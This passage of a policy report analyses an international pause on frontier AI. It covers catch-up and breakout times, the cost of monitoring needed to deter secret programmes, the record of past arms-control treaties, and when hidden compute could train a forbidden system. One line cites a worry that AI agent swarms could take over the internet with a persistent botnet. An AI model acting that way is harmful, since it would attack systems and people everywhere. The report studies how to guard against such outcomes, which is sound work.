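*T*\* is the catch-up time in months, and ln is the natural logarithm. *G*<sub>0</sub> is the gap when the leader stops, *a* is the monthly progress from the follower's own research, and δ is the share of the remaining gap that diffusion closes each month. *u* is the ratio of the speed of diffusion to the speed of the follower's own research when the leader stops.

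For example, if one unit is the progress the leader makes in a month, the gap is 6 units. Suppose the follower's own research adds 0.204 units a month and δ is 0.132. Diffusion then adds about 0.8 units in the first month, and the follower keeps pace with the leader until the leader stops. The ratio *u* is about 3.9, so the follower closes the gap in ln(4.9)/0.132, or 12 months. It closes more than two-thirds of the gap in the first six months, but the rest takes another six.

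Gan took the twelve months, like the six-month lead, from the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (2026), which puts China's lag at 4 to 8 months and estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted. Nobody has measured how much of the follower's initial progress comes from diffusion, but the formula gives the share needed for both estimates to be right. It is about 80% with a six-month lag, 94% with a four-month lag and 58% with an eight-month lag.

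This helps to explain why Scher and colleagues allow only about six months for a pause by America alone. Six months is roughly the length of the American lead, and the formula gives the same answer for a follower that copies nothing. So the difference between six months and twelve depends on how much Chinese companies rely on American work. The AI Futures Project thinks they rely on it heavily, both for models to distil and for algorithms.

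### The lead lost in a lone pause

With the numbers above, a country that paused alone for six months would lose about two-thirds of its lead in capability. If it then restarted at its old speed, it could recover much of that loss, the first half in about five months, because the follower would have little to copy and would fall behind again. If the follower had relied entirely on its own research, the leader would recover nothing, because both would advance at the same speed.

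A leader could also slow down instead of stopping. In Gan's full model, where research speeds up as models improve, the leader stays ahead if it spends at least 0.85% of its compute on capability research, compared with 50% at full speed. But at that minimum, the two countries are level by the end, and the leader has no time to react.

The effect of a pause depends heavily on how the paused country uses its chips. In Gan's simulation, the chance of a catastrophe is 80% when both countries race. When the leader alone pauses for twelve months, the chance falls to 29% if it moves its research compute into safety work, but only to 71% if all its compute goes to customers. The starting risk is an assumption, also taken from the AI Futures Project, so the comparison between scenarios is more useful than the percentages.

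Amodei hopes for an extra year or two of safety work, but a unilateral pause would provide a year at most. The AI Futures Project estimates a similar limit for domestic rules and says that international agreements could provide years, potentially decades. It still favours starting with domestic rules, because American companies that slow down leave weaker models for Chinese companies to distil and steal, and the United States could speed up again if China were about to take the lead.

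### How growing compute shortens catch-up time

If both countries pause, the gap between their best models stays the same. But chips keep accumulating, so the later the trailing country starts cheating, the faster it can do its own research.

Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months and that research speed grows with the square root of compute. The follower's own research would then go twice as fast after one year and four times as fast after two. A programme that starts on the first day of the pause needs 12 months to catch up. One that starts after a year needs 8.6 months, and one that starts after two years needs 5.7 months.

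A doubling every six months is close to the recent growth of OpenAI's compute but faster than the nine-month doubling in world chip sales. The table shows what Gan's equations give for other growth rates, with the same starting values in every row. Gan reports the first three figures in the top row, and the others are calculated from the same equations. The cap on chip output is the one described earlier.

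| Compute during the pause | Breach at the start | After one year | After two years | After five years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Doubles every six months | 12 months | 8.6 | 5.7 | 1.1 |
| Doubles every nine months | 13 | 10 | 8 | 3 |
| Chip output capped from the first day | 13 | 12 | 11 | 9 |
| No growth | 15 | 15 | 15 | 15 |

If compute stops growing, catch-up time stays at 15 months instead of shrinking. This is longer than Gan's estimate of 12 months because Gan assumes that the follower receives new chips while it catches up. If compute first grows at Gan's rate for two years and then stops, catch-up time settles at only about 6.6 months.

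In a five-year pause, a cap on chip output leaves nine months to respond to a secret programme, compared with one to three months without it. The cap makes hardly any difference to the time available in a six-month pause.

These figures leave out new algorithms published during a pause, because in Gan's model only new chips and better models speed up the follower's research. A secret programme could use those algorithms too, which would shorten its catch-up time even with no new chips. Gan also assumes that the violator has the growing compute of a national programme. That assumption fits a government that secretly diverts its declared data centres to training much better than it fits a programme relying on a hidden stock of ageing chips, which would take longer to catch up.

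A programme with a quarter of that compute and no new chips would do its own research half as fast and need about 21 months. That estimate is probably too low, because the model assumes that diffusion helps a follower equally however few chips it has. In practice, copying a leading AI system also takes training runs, which need chips.

### What governments would pay to deter a breach

A shorter catch-up time requires inspectors to find a breach sooner, which costs more. Gan compares that cost with what each government gains from the pause, using four outcomes for a country, each with a value.

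| Symbol | Outcome for the country | Value in the example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| *C* | Both countries pause | 2.5 |
| *T* | It cheats, and the other does not respond in time | 3.2 |
| *R* | Both countries race | 1.0 |
| *S* | It keeps waiting while the other cheats | 0.6 |

To get these values, Gan gives each country 1 point for surviving and 4 points for strategic control. The two countries split the 4 points equally if both pause or both develop AI. The chance of catastrophe is 10% if neither develops AI, 20% if one does and 40% if both do. Gan subtracts 0.2 points for pausing and 0.8 for developing AI. The value of a joint pause to each country is therefore 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5.

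Each government does best by cheating while the other waits. Without monitoring both would therefore race, although both prefer a joint pause.

Suppose monitoring would detect a breach at a rate of *m* findings per month. A finding is useful only within the first *w* months of the breach, where *w* is the catch-up time minus the months the other country needs to restart its own programme. (Gan calls *w* the response window, but it runs from the start of the breach, not from its discovery.) Monitoring catches a cheat in time with probability 1 − *e*<sup>−*mw*</sup>. If so, the other country restarts, and the cheat gets the value of a race, *R*, instead of *T*.

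Cheating stops being worthwhile once *m* reaches ξ/*w*. The symbol ξ measures how tempting it is:

ξ = ln[(*T* − *R*)/(*C* − *R*)]

In the example this is ln(2.2/1.5), or 0.383. But monitoring costs each country η for every unit of *m*, and no government will pay more than it gains from pausing instead of racing, which is *C* − *R*. So *m* can be at most (*C* − *R*)/η. Both governments will keep the agreement only if the monitoring they need is no more than the monitoring they will pay for:

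ξ/*w* ≤ (*C* − *R*)/η

Gan sets η at 27. The right side is then 1.5/27, or 0.056 findings a month, and the condition holds as long as *w* is at least 6.9 months. If the other country can restart immediately, *w* equals catch-up time, which falls to 6.9 months at month 18.9 of the pause. After that, monitoring could still deter a breach, but each country would do better by racing. At month 24, each would be left with 0.7 points after subtracting the burden of monitoring, compared with 1.0 from racing.

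Little monitoring is needed to satisfy this condition. On the first day, inspectors need to find a breach at a rate of 0.032 a month, or once in 31 months on average. A cheat then has a 32% chance of getting caught in time, which is enough to deter cheating because the cheat stands to lose 1.5 points and gain only 0.7.

A government that fears a secret programme more than it wants to win would not be satisfied with that, because anyone who cheats anyway has a 68% chance of success. Cutting that chance to 10% would take about 0.19 findings a month even on the first day, more than three times the rate either government would accept in the example.

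### What brings the date forward or puts it back

The table gives the last month in which both governments would still choose to keep the agreement, in a planned pause of 36 months.

| Change from the example | Last month |
| --- | --- |
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | The agreement never starts |
| Response takes one month | 14.8 |
| Response takes two months | 10.9 |
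| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Both countries do the same safety research | 25.5 |
| Leader would get 55% of control in a race | 10.8 |
| Diffusion supplies 41% of the follower's progress | 2.5 |
| Follower has the leader's compute and copies nothing | The agreement never starts |

Each month that a government needs to restart its own programme in response to a secret one shortens the agreement by about four months.

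Cheaper monitoring helps most. At half the cost, governments can afford to detect a breach within 3.4 months, and catch-up time stays longer than that for almost the whole pause. Month 31.8 is when a new breach could no longer succeed before the planned restart, not when the agreement fails.

Matched safety research can make the agreement last longer. In Gan's base case, the follower learns about safety half as fast as the leader does at full speed. If the treaty makes the follower keep up with the leader, a 36-month joint pause becomes about a third less risky in the simulation. When Gan applies that reduction to the 10% risk in the example, the value of a joint pause rises from 2.5 to 2.6. This makes cheating less tempting and monitoring more worthwhile, so the agreement lasts until month 25.5. Inspectors would also have to verify the safety work, and the benefit disappears if that raises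 the cost of monitoring by 27%.

The last two rows are discouraging. A follower's own research doesn't slow as the gap closes, and it speeds up with more compute. A follower with as much compute as the leader catches up in 4.4 months even if it copies nothing, so deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring. No agreement can start at the example's prices, but one can if monitoring costs half as much.

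If two countries have equal capability, a cheat is ahead from the first day, so the time available needs a different measure. Gan asks how large a lead would be decisive. If a decisive lead equals the progress the leader would make at full speed in the first twelve months after the starting milestone, the agreement lasts until month 12.4. If six months' worth of progress is enough, the agreement never starts.

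Where China and the United States fall on this scale is uncertain. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026), written for the research group Forethought, puts the American advantage in AI compute at about nine to one, which would give China about 11% of the American total. In Gan's base case, the follower's own research is so slow that it would need only 1.7% of the leader's compute. By Gan's square-root rule, a follower with 11% of the leader's compute and equal efficiency would catch up between eight and nine months from the first day, and the agreement would last about half a year. China may well use its compute less efficiently, but the base case is probably still somewhat generous about the time available.

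Governments can also lengthen catch-up time directly. Halving the rate of diffusion, for instance through better security at the leading laboratories, raises it from 12 months to 14.9 months, and slowing the follower's own research by a quarter raises it to 13.5 months.

### When the restart comes before the breach succeeds

A secret programme gains little if the pause ends before the programme has caught up with the leader, because the leader then restarts while still ahead, even if inspectors have found nothing. Gan's test is that the leader must restart within the catch-up time, either because it has discovered the breach and acted or because the pause has run out.

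If a secret programme needs twelve months to catch up with the leader, it cannot do so during a six-month pause, even without inspections. If catch-up takes only 4.4 months, as it does for a follower with as much compute as the leader, a secret programme could succeed only if it started in the first six or seven weeks of the pause.

At Gan's growth rate, the remaining time in a five-year pause is longer than the catch-up time until about the last month, so only that month is safe. If compute stopped growing on the first day, the last fifteen months would be safe.

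Replacing a long pause with a series of short ones protects the leader only if the leader inspects for breaches before each renewal and is really prepared to restart development. If governments renew a six-month pause without inspecting, a secret programme that began in the first term continues into the second.

Gan also shows why a fixed standard for inspections fails. A treaty might require inspectors to detect any breach within a year, which is good enough on the first day of the pause. If a programme starts at month 12 and inspectors find it ten months later, they have met the standard, but the programme overtook the leader more than a month before they found it. The time allowed for detection has to shrink as the pause goes on, or the restart has to come earlier.

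### How much weight the model can bear

The 18.9-month figure deserves very little weight. Gan acknowledges that the values for survival and control are not based on evidence, and the other payoffs are also illustrative.

Gan also tries the risks from the simulated scenario itself, where a race leads to catastrophe 80% of the time and a completed 36-month pause does so 2.3% of the time. A government that discovered a breach would then rather keep waiting than join the race, so its threat to restart is not believable and no amount of monitoring can deter cheating. After six months of safety research, the race is safe enough to make the threat believable, and the agreement works from month 6.1 to month 10.4. If full-speed development carries a 25% risk instead of 75%, the threat is believable from the start, but pausing is worth so much less that the agreement lasts only until month 0.1.

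The cost of monitoring is also an invented number, which Gan keeps constant throughout the pause. It could fall as inspectors gain experience and better tools, or rise as the number of chips grows. Under the condition above, for the agreement to hold after five years at Gan's growth rate, monitoring would have to cost about a sixth of what Gan assumes. If compute doubles every nine months, it would have to cost a little under half. If chip output were capped from the first day, the cost would not have to fall.

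The most important assumption is that overtaking the leader, even temporarily, decides the contest. Gan's own simulation gives a reason to doubt this. If the follower cheats from the first day and the leader waits the full 36 months, the follower gets ahead. But the leader then restarts with far more research capacity and is still first to reach AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, at month 39.6. Parrack's argument also casts doubt on the assumption. As AI takes over more research and other work, a country with more chips can run more AI researchers and experiments, so a lead of a few months matters less than the difference in compute.

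However, a government with temporarily superior AI might use it straight away, for example to sabotage its rival's data centres. Nobody knows how large a lead that would take. Governments have much more time than Gan's dates suggest if being overtaken temporarily is harmless, but they may have almost none if a few weeks of superiority are enough for such an attack.

The model also covers only one round of decisions and assumes that every finding is public and true. False alarms would make agreement harder. Repeated renewal could make it easier, because governments that expect to deal with each other for years have more to lose by cheating. Even when the condition holds, both governments could still race, since neither wants to be the only one to stop.

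In every case Gan examined where governments have any time to respond, they have less of it after two years, as long as compute keeps growing. Doubling the assumed time from automated software engineering to AI better than the best scientists only moves the date from month 18.9 to month 19.1.

### Setting the limit by breakout time

Catch-up time is an imperfect guide to danger, because the leader may have stopped at a harmless level, and a violator that was already the leader has no catching up to do. A limit could instead be based on breakout time, the time a well-resourced violator would need to get from the best permitted systems to dangerous ones.

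The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran limited enrichment to keep the country at least a year away from having enough material for a bomb, so that other governments would have time to respond. The parties to an AI agreement would likewise agree on a breakout time, then maintain it by adjusting the limits on how capable the models people use may be and how many chips anyone may hold. A stricter limit on one allows a looser limit on the other.

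A limit based on the time needed to answer a secret programme can be much lower than one based on which systems are dangerous. Each generation of models helps to build the next, so progress may speed up as developers get closer to a dangerous system. A violator with a harmless model could therefore be only a few months from a dangerous one.

Gan's formula for equal rivals gives an idea of how much lower the limit has to be. Suppose the parties want a violator with the leader's resources to need at least twelve months to reach the danger level. If compute stops growing on the first day, they can set the limit about nine months of full-speed progress below that level, however long the pause lasts. If compute keeps doubling every six months, the limit has to be about 28 months below it to still leave twelve months after a two-year pause, and about 60 months below it for a five-year pause.

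By that standard, the frontier may already be too high. In September 2026, Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of AI agents could be capable of taking over the entire internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers. If he is right, a violator with a leading company's resources would have needed at most a year to reach that capability after a pause at the September frontier. A longer breakout time would require limiting chips much more tightly or deleting the strongest existing models. Deletion would set violators back only to the level of the best downloadable model, since nobody can recall its copies.

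Breakout time is also far harder to measure for AI than for a bomb. Inspectors can weigh enriched uranium, and each kilogram takes about the same work to produce. No comparable measure exists for how close a programme is to a dangerous AI system, so the parties would need a wide margin. For example, if they aim for a breakout time of three years and overestimate it by a factor of three, they still have one year to respond.

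The limit would also have to change during the pause. If someone published a much more efficient training method in the third year, breakout time would drop at once, and the authority in charge would have to withdraw models that people were already using or cut the number of chips that companies could hold. Companies and governments would have to accept in advance that they could lose systems they had built legally because of someone else's discovery.

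## Why enforcement weakens over the years

In Gan's model, governments value a pause as much in its third year as on its first day, and inspectors stay equally effective throughout. Past agreements suggest otherwise. Astral Codex Ten calls the collapse of the deal the biggest risk of going too slowly under Plan A, ahead of hidden chips and better technology. It concludes that governments should get what they want from an agreement within a decade or two.

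### Six processes and their early signs

People forget why they wanted a pause, and a pause that works prevents the accidents that would remind them. Lippert (2025) remarks in *Adversarial conventional arms control in Europe* that successful agreements "slip into the shadows of the mundane". Exemptions are an early sign of this forgetting. In October 2014, after accidents at federal laboratories, the US government stopped funding gain-of-function experiments that could make influenza, SARS and MERS viruses more dangerous. The halt affected 21 projects, and the National Institutes of Health later let ten continue. But exemptions can also reflect learning. Biologists relaxed their recombinant DNA rules within a few years largely because the experiments had done no harm. Outsiders may find it hard to tell whether a government has forgotten a danger or learned that it was small.

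An election can change a country's policy on a pause. A six-month pause may fit between two American presidential elections, but a five-year pause includes at least one and a ten-year pause at least two. President Obama's government agreed the Iran nuclear deal in 2015, and President Trump withdrew from it in May 2018, while inspectors were still reporting that Iran was keeping to its limits. The first sign of a withdrawal is usually a politician's promise to leave, but *Why do Countries Walk Away from International Organizations?* (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, 2026) reports that governments carry out only about 10% of their threats to withdraw.

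The forbidden technology also becomes more valuable each year, because cheaper chips and better algorithms increase the reward for breaking an AI pause. Early signs of this would be companies asking for exceptions or smugglers charging higher prices. Under the Montreal Protocol, which phases out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, the banned chemicals instead lost most of their value because manufacturers developed substitutes.

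Inspectors can lose their funding even if no country leaves. IDDRI, a French policy institute, calculates that the organisations the United States announced it would leave between January 2025 and January 2026 received only 4% of what it paid international organisations in 2023. But total US contributions have fallen sharply since 2023, and in 2026 could be a quarter of what they were in 2024. An AI inspectorate that lost funding would first leave posts unfilled and postpone visits. A constant budget would also become inadequate, because the stock of chips to inspect keeps growing even under a cap on output.

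When technology outgrows a rule, products start to appear just inside the limit. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 restricted the battleships and aircraft carriers of five naval powers but not the number of their cruisers, so the navies built cruisers of the largest permitted size, 10,000 tons. A growing number of training runs just below the 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP limit in MIRI's draft would be a similar warning.

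Finally, the parties may quarrel about something else, and this can disrupt enforcement. Such a quarrel could happen at any time, but it is more likely to happen during a longer pause. New START limited American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons. Its inspections stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic, and in August 2022, during the war in Ukraine, Russia refused to let them resume. Russia suspended its participation in the treaty in February 2023. When the treaty expired in February 2026, there had been no inspections for almost six years. Cancelled visits and meetings are the first signs of such a disruption to look for.

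### Nine agreements compared

| Agreement | Length | Verification | Ending |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Recombinant DNA moratorium | 7 months, 1974–75 | None beyond scrutiny by other scientists | Scientists agreed on safety rules |
| Nuclear test moratorium | 34 months, 1958–61 | No inspectors, but each side had its own detectors | Soviet Union resumed testing |
| US gain-of-function funding pause | 38 months, 2014–17 | Control of federal grants | Case-by-case review replaced it |
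| Washington Naval Treaty | 13 years in force, 1923–36 | No inspectors, but large warships are hard to hide | Japan gave two years' notice |
| Iran nuclear deal | 28 months with the US, 2016–18 | International inspectors and continuous monitoring | US left, and Iran exceeded the limits from 2019 |
| START | 15 years, 1994–2009 | Inspections and data exchange | Term ran out |
| New START | 15 years, 2011–26 | Inspections until 2020 and data exchange until 2023 | Russia suspended participation, then the term ran out |
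| Biological Weapons Convention | Since 1975 | None | Still in force, despite secret Soviet violations until about 1992 |
| Montreal Protocol | Since 1989 | National reports and measurements of the atmosphere | Still in force, with tighter limits |

Good verification did not guarantee that an agreement would last. The Iran deal had the most intrusive inspections of any agreement in the table, and the United States left after 28 months. The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors and has lasted 51 years, but the Soviet Union ran a large secret weapons programme for about the first 17 of them. An agreement can therefore remain in force for years while one party violates it.

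The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American defence think tank, argues that authoritarian states hostile to the West typically violate arms control limits that become inconvenient. The Soviet weapons programme fits that description. But Japan left the naval treaty by giving the required notice, and the United States left the Iran deal while Iran was complying.

Most of the agreements that broke down did so openly. Even inspectors who are good at finding secret programmes cannot stop a government from announcing that it is leaving. An open exit at least gives the other parties more time to respond than a secret programme would, because they learn of it on the day it happens.

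All nine agreements lasted longer than six months, including those without inspections. This is mildly encouraging for a short pause, but the sample may leave out moratoriums that collapsed in their first weeks, since historians would probably pay little attention to them.

### How often agreements end

Countries rarely withdraw formally from treaties or international organisations. Helfer, in *Terminating Treaties*, counts 1,546 withdrawals from 5,416 multilateral agreements between 1945 and 2004. The withdrawals were concentrated in 191 of the agreements (3.5%), which lost about eight members each. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas count 387 withdrawals from international organisations between 1914 and 2022, or three to four a year, with no rise in recent years. About half of the countries that left later returned.

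According to Good Authority's *Exiting an international organization*, by the same two political scientists, countries withdrew from an organisation in 2% of country-years. Each country belongs to many organisations, so its chance of leaving any particular one is much lower. But the United States may now be more likely to leave than the past record suggests. It had never left more than two formal organisations in a year before January 2026, when it announced plans to leave six, along with 60 other bodies.

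Organisations themselves cease to exist more often than these figures suggest. *Death of international organizations* (Eilstrup-Sangiovanni, 2018) traced 561 that governments founded between 1815 and 2005, and found that 39% had ceased to exist by 2015, at an average age of 23. Of the 561, 47 (about 8%) lasted less than ten years.

In the statistical model, security organisations, a category that includes disarmament bodies, ended without a successor or a merger at about 1.8 times the rate of economic organisations and 3.8 times the rate of technical ones. Closures also clustered around the two world wars and after the Cold War. An AI inspectorate would do technical work for a security purpose, so its risk may lie between that of technical and security organisations.

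The legal form of an agreement matters too. Nyarko, in *Giving the Treaty a Purpose*, studied 7,966 American agreements in force at some point between 1982 and 2012. Some were treaties, which need two-thirds of the Senate, and the rest were executive agreements, which do not. Over those three decades, a typical agreement had a 15% chance of going out of force if it was a treaty and a 50% chance if it was an executive agreement. If the risk is constant over time, this gives the following probabilities:

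| Form of agreement | Six months | Five years | Ten years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Senate treaty | 0.3% | 3% | 5% |
| Executive agreement | 1% | 11% | 21% |

Part of the difference probably comes from how committed presidents already were when they chose to seek a treaty. The study controls for the subject, the partner country and the balance of power in Washington, but it can't measure commitment directly. An agreement may also go out of force because it has achieved its purpose.

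For an AI pause, all these rates are best read as lower limits. Most of the agreements behind them cover routine matters, and few governments have a strong reason to abandon such agreements. The rates also leave out secret violations and cases where inspections quietly stop.

### How far the record applies to AI

Even the arms control cases are a biased sample, because governments sign agreements they expect to tolerate. Lippert found that 22 of 29 agreements on conventional forces kept the existing military balance, and that stronger states conceded parity at most. A pause that keeps America's lead in AI would fit this pattern. A common ceiling that lets China catch up would require the United States to concede parity, the most that stronger states conceded in these cases. But Astral Codex Ten argues that an enforced tie would appeal to China, which is behind.

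A pause is harder to maintain when more countries can do what it prohibits. Only three countries took part in the nuclear test moratorium. France stayed out and exploded its first bomb in 1960, and the Soviet Union used the French tests to justify resuming its own. For now, an AI pause depends mainly on the United States and China, because few other countries could build leading systems. As the compute needed for a dangerous system falls, more countries could build one, and any country that did could give the others a reason to resume development.

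Violations were easier to detect in most of the historical cases than they would be under an AI pause. Seismometers and air sampling in other countries can detect a nuclear explosion, and atmospheric measurements help to enforce the Montreal Protocol. Even with those measurements, one breach took years to expose. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of CFC-11, a banned chemical, had been rising for several years. They traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions then fell. Large data centres are also hard to hide, but there is no equivalent of atmospheric measurement for small clusters or new algorithms.

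None of the nine cases involved a technology with both the military and the commercial value of AI. Nobody makes money from a nuclear test, and makers of ozone-destroying chemicals could sell substitutes. Both generals and investors would press to relax an AI pause, probably earlier than in most of these cases.

More encouragingly, great-power rivalry did not reliably cause the agreements in Lippert's study to fail, so hostility between America and China is not enough by itself to predict that a pause would collapse.

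### Company pledges and export controls

In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy. As GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains, the company committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. On 24 February 2026, 29 months later, it replaced the policy with a version that dropped the pledge. An executive said that unilateral commitments did not make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

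Anthropic (2026) says the new version of its Responsible Scaling Policy keeps what worked and makes the company's decisions more transparent and accountable. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) itself provides for published risk reports and external review, and has an appendix on commitments that relate to competitors. The blogger Zvi reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many close observers think the company broke its word, and that some now consider all such promises by laboratories worthless.

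That last conclusion goes too far, but the pledge had an obvious weakness. Anthropic alone wrote the rules and could change them, and their version history lists eight versions between September 2023 and May 2026. The pledge would also have been easy to keep until the company actually had to stop, so its 29 months are weak evidence of how long a company would keep to a real pause.

American controls on chip exports have changed even though they have the force of law. In October 2022 the Commerce Department barred sales of Nvidia's best AI chips, the A100 and H100, to China. Nvidia designed slower versions that stayed just within the limits, and the government tightened the rules a year later. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued a much broader rule on exports to most of the world. The Trump administration withdrew it in May, two days before companies had to comply.

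The government also changed its treatment of individual chips. In April 2025 it restricted the H20, which Nvidia had designed to meet the 2023 rules, but in July it said sales could resume. That December President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200, a better chip than either one in the original ban, with a quarter of the revenue going to the government. Within 38 months of the original ban, technology had outgrown the rule, a new president had taken over and the government had gained a financial interest in the sales.

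Five commitments that never had the backing of a ratified treaty ended or were loosened after 28 to 38 months. The United States left the Iran deal after 28 months, and Anthropic's pledge lasted 29. The nuclear test moratorium lasted 34 months and the gain-of-function pause 38. After 38 months of chip export controls, the American government allowed sales of a better chip than those it first banned. Five hand-picked cases that changed for different reasons can't establish a rule, but they suggest that an informal commitment can sustain a six-month pause, and that a five-year pause needs something firmer before the end of its second year.

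### Clauses that slow the decay

An agreement can be written to end unless the parties renew it, or to continue unless one of them leaves. The second kind tends to last longer, because a government has to act openly to end it. The Washington Naval Treaty would have continued past 1936 if Japan had not given notice that it was ending the treaty. New START allowed only one extension, of up to five years, which the parties used in 2021, so they needed a new agreement by 2026, when they were barely cooperating. Even friendlier governments can miss such a deadline. START expired 14 months before New START took effect, and inspections stopped in between.

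Statistical evidence on automatic renewal is scarce. Only four of the 218 dead organisations in Eilstrup-Sangiovanni's data ended because their founding treaty expired, but most organisations have no fixed term. Another option is a trial period, for which Helfer cites the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. It began with a term of 25 years, and its members extended it indefinitely in 1995.

Regular reviews help if the people conducting them can change the rules. Under the Montreal Protocol, experts report at least every four years, and the parties can then tighten limits on chemicals already covered without ratifying a new treaty. The Biological Weapons Convention also has regular reviews, but its members decide by consensus and have never agreed on verification. Scher and colleagues would give decisions to a small executive council, initially just the United States and China, so that it can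 adjust limits quickly. Speed matters because a fixed compute limit becomes less effective every year. However, other countries would have to follow rules they had no say in. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni also finds that organisations with more members last longer, though this may be partly because successful ones attract members.

A notice period gives the remaining parties time to respond. It usually lasts six or twelve months, according to Helfer, and the departing country's obligations continue until it ends. The delay also allows time to bargain. In 2018 the United States announced that it would leave the Universal Postal Union, won lower costs, and cancelled its withdrawal before the notice period ended.

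Article XV of the draft treaty on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book about superintelligence, would let a country withdraw only if it decides that "extraordinary events" have put its supreme interests in danger. The country would have to give twelve months' notice and, during that time, help inspectors certify that it could not build dangerous AI after leaving. A government that believes its supreme interests are in danger is unlikely to give inspectors that help.

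A notice period for withdrawal also gives everyone time to prepare for a race. Japan announced its exit from the naval treaty in December 1934, and Britain began building two new battleships on 1 January 1937, the day after the treaty ended. In an AI pause, governments could spend the notice period buying chips and planning training runs without breaking any rule, unless the pause agreement froze chip deliveries during that time.

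Leaving a treaty also hurts a country in later negotiations. Averell Schmidt, a political scientist, finds that the treaty's other members ratify 7.9% fewer agreements with a country in the seven years after it withdraws. That might discourage a government with only mild complaints, but it would hardly stop one that expects to win decisive control of AI.

Independent inspectors seem to help. Lippert compared 19 agreements and found that giving real authority to an independent body was sufficient for success, though another test on the same number of agreements showed only a weak correlation. Strict enforcement also doesn't seem to make countries leave organisations. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas tested for a link and found none. The Congressional Research Service's *Arms Control and Nonproliferation* adds that monitoring can give warning of attempts to evade an agreement.

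The evidence for independent funding is mostly anecdotal. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni describes the European commission that managed the lower Danube from 1856, which collected dues from ships and kept its own treasury. It was one of only three European organisations out of twelve to survive the First World War. It also provided a service that governments could not easily replace, so its survival may not have depended on its income. For an AI inspectorate, a charge of 0.1% on chip sales at their late-2025 level would bring in about $240 million a year. A yearly fee on every monitored chip would provide steadier income, because sales would fall if governments halted production.

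Shared benefits give countries a reason to stay in an agreement. Since 1991, a fund under the Montreal Protocol has helped developing countries pay to replace the banned chemicals, and every member of the United Nations has joined the treaty. Good substitutes and trade restrictions on non-members also helped, so nobody can say how much of this was due to the fund. Scher and colleagues would offer members security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. Under Plan A, other countries would get data centres on their territory, access to the permitted AI systems and a share of the wealth that AI produces. These benefits can grow each year as long as the plan lets AI improve. Under a full pause, countries can share only the benefits of existing systems, which after ten years may look small compared with what a country expects to gain from breaking the agreement.

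## When each loophole opens and when each measure can be ready

A loophole in a pause opens when there is enough unmonitored compute to train a forbidden system. Any measure against it has to be working by then, so governments have to start early enough to set it up in time. For several measures, that means starting before the pause begins.

### Calculating the opening date

Let *R* be the FLOP that a forbidden system needs when the pause begins, and *U* the FLOP that an unmonitored actor can perform in a year. Better algorithms divide *R* by a factor *a* each year, and hardware growth multiplies *U* by a factor *h*. The loophole opens after *T* years, when the actor can perform the whole run in one year:

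*T* = ln(*R*/*U*)/(ln *a* + ln *h*)

If *R* is 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, about the size of the largest training runs at the start of 2025, and *U* is 2 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP, what sixteen H100s perform in a year, the actor falls short by a factor of 500. If algorithms improve threefold a year and the hardware stays the same, *T* is ln 500/ln 3, or 5.7 years. If the hardware's computing power also grows 1.4-fold a year, the rate at which chips gain computation per watt, *T* is 4.3 years.

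*T* is the date when a one-year run can start, so the system is finished a year later. At threefold progress, a violator gains almost nothing by choosing a longer or shorter run. At a quarter of that rate, waiting for better methods helps less, so a run of about three and a half years would finish two years sooner than a one-year run.

The largest runs have grown since early 2025. The extrapolation that put them at about 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP in mid-2026 gives roughly 10<sup>27</sup> by the end of that year. The table shows when each loophole opens, in years, for both values of *R*.

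| Case | *R* = 10<sup>26</sup> | *R* = 10<sup>27</sup> |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Threefold progress, constant hardware | 5.7 | 7.8 |
| Hardware grows 1.4-fold a year | 4.3 | 5.9 |
| 9% of chips fail each year, with no replacements | 6.2 | 8.5 |
| Ten times as much hidden compute | 3.6 | 5.7 |
| Tenfold progress | 2.7 | 3.7 |
| Half the threefold rate | 11 | 16 |
| A quarter of the threefold rate | 23 | 31 |
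| A quarter of the rate, hardware grows 1.4-fold | 10 | 14 |

The second column applies only if the parties allow everything up to the present frontier. They might instead want to forbid any system as capable as one that took 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP to train in early 2025. The compute needed to train such a system has fallen threefold a year for almost two years, to about 1.2 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. After another 3.7 years at that rate, sixteen H100s could train it in a year.

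The date depends most on the rate of algorithmic progress. Across the plausible range of rates, the date for *R* = 10<sup>26</sup> varies from under three years to 23. If progress is threefold a year, a tenfold error in *R* or *U* moves the date by only 2.1 years, and a single jump as large as the transformer, worth a factor of about seven, would bring it forward by 1.8 years.

Hardware growth matters much more when algorithms improve slowly. Slowing algorithmic progress to a quarter of its usual rate gains 17 years if the hidden hardware stays the same, but only six if that hardware grows 1.4-fold a year. A research restriction therefore loses about two-thirds of its benefit if violators can keep upgrading their chips.

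A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement of *AI 2040* guessed that heavy restrictions on compute supply would, in many cases, gain 15 to 30 years by themselves. The commenter gave no calculation, but the guess matches the second column at half and a quarter of the usual rate. It would be far too optimistic if progress continued at close to threefold a year.

All these dates assume sixteen chips. For a cluster of 1,000 H100s whose hardware grows 1.4-fold a year, the loophole for a run of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP opens after 1.5 years of threefold progress. For 10,000 H100s, it is open from the first day.

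### Declarations, orders and laws

Companies could declare their largest clusters and training runs within weeks, because they already log the jobs they run. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) reports that the EU, the United States and China already have some self-reporting requirements for AI developers. It adds that self-reporting doesn't replace external oversight.

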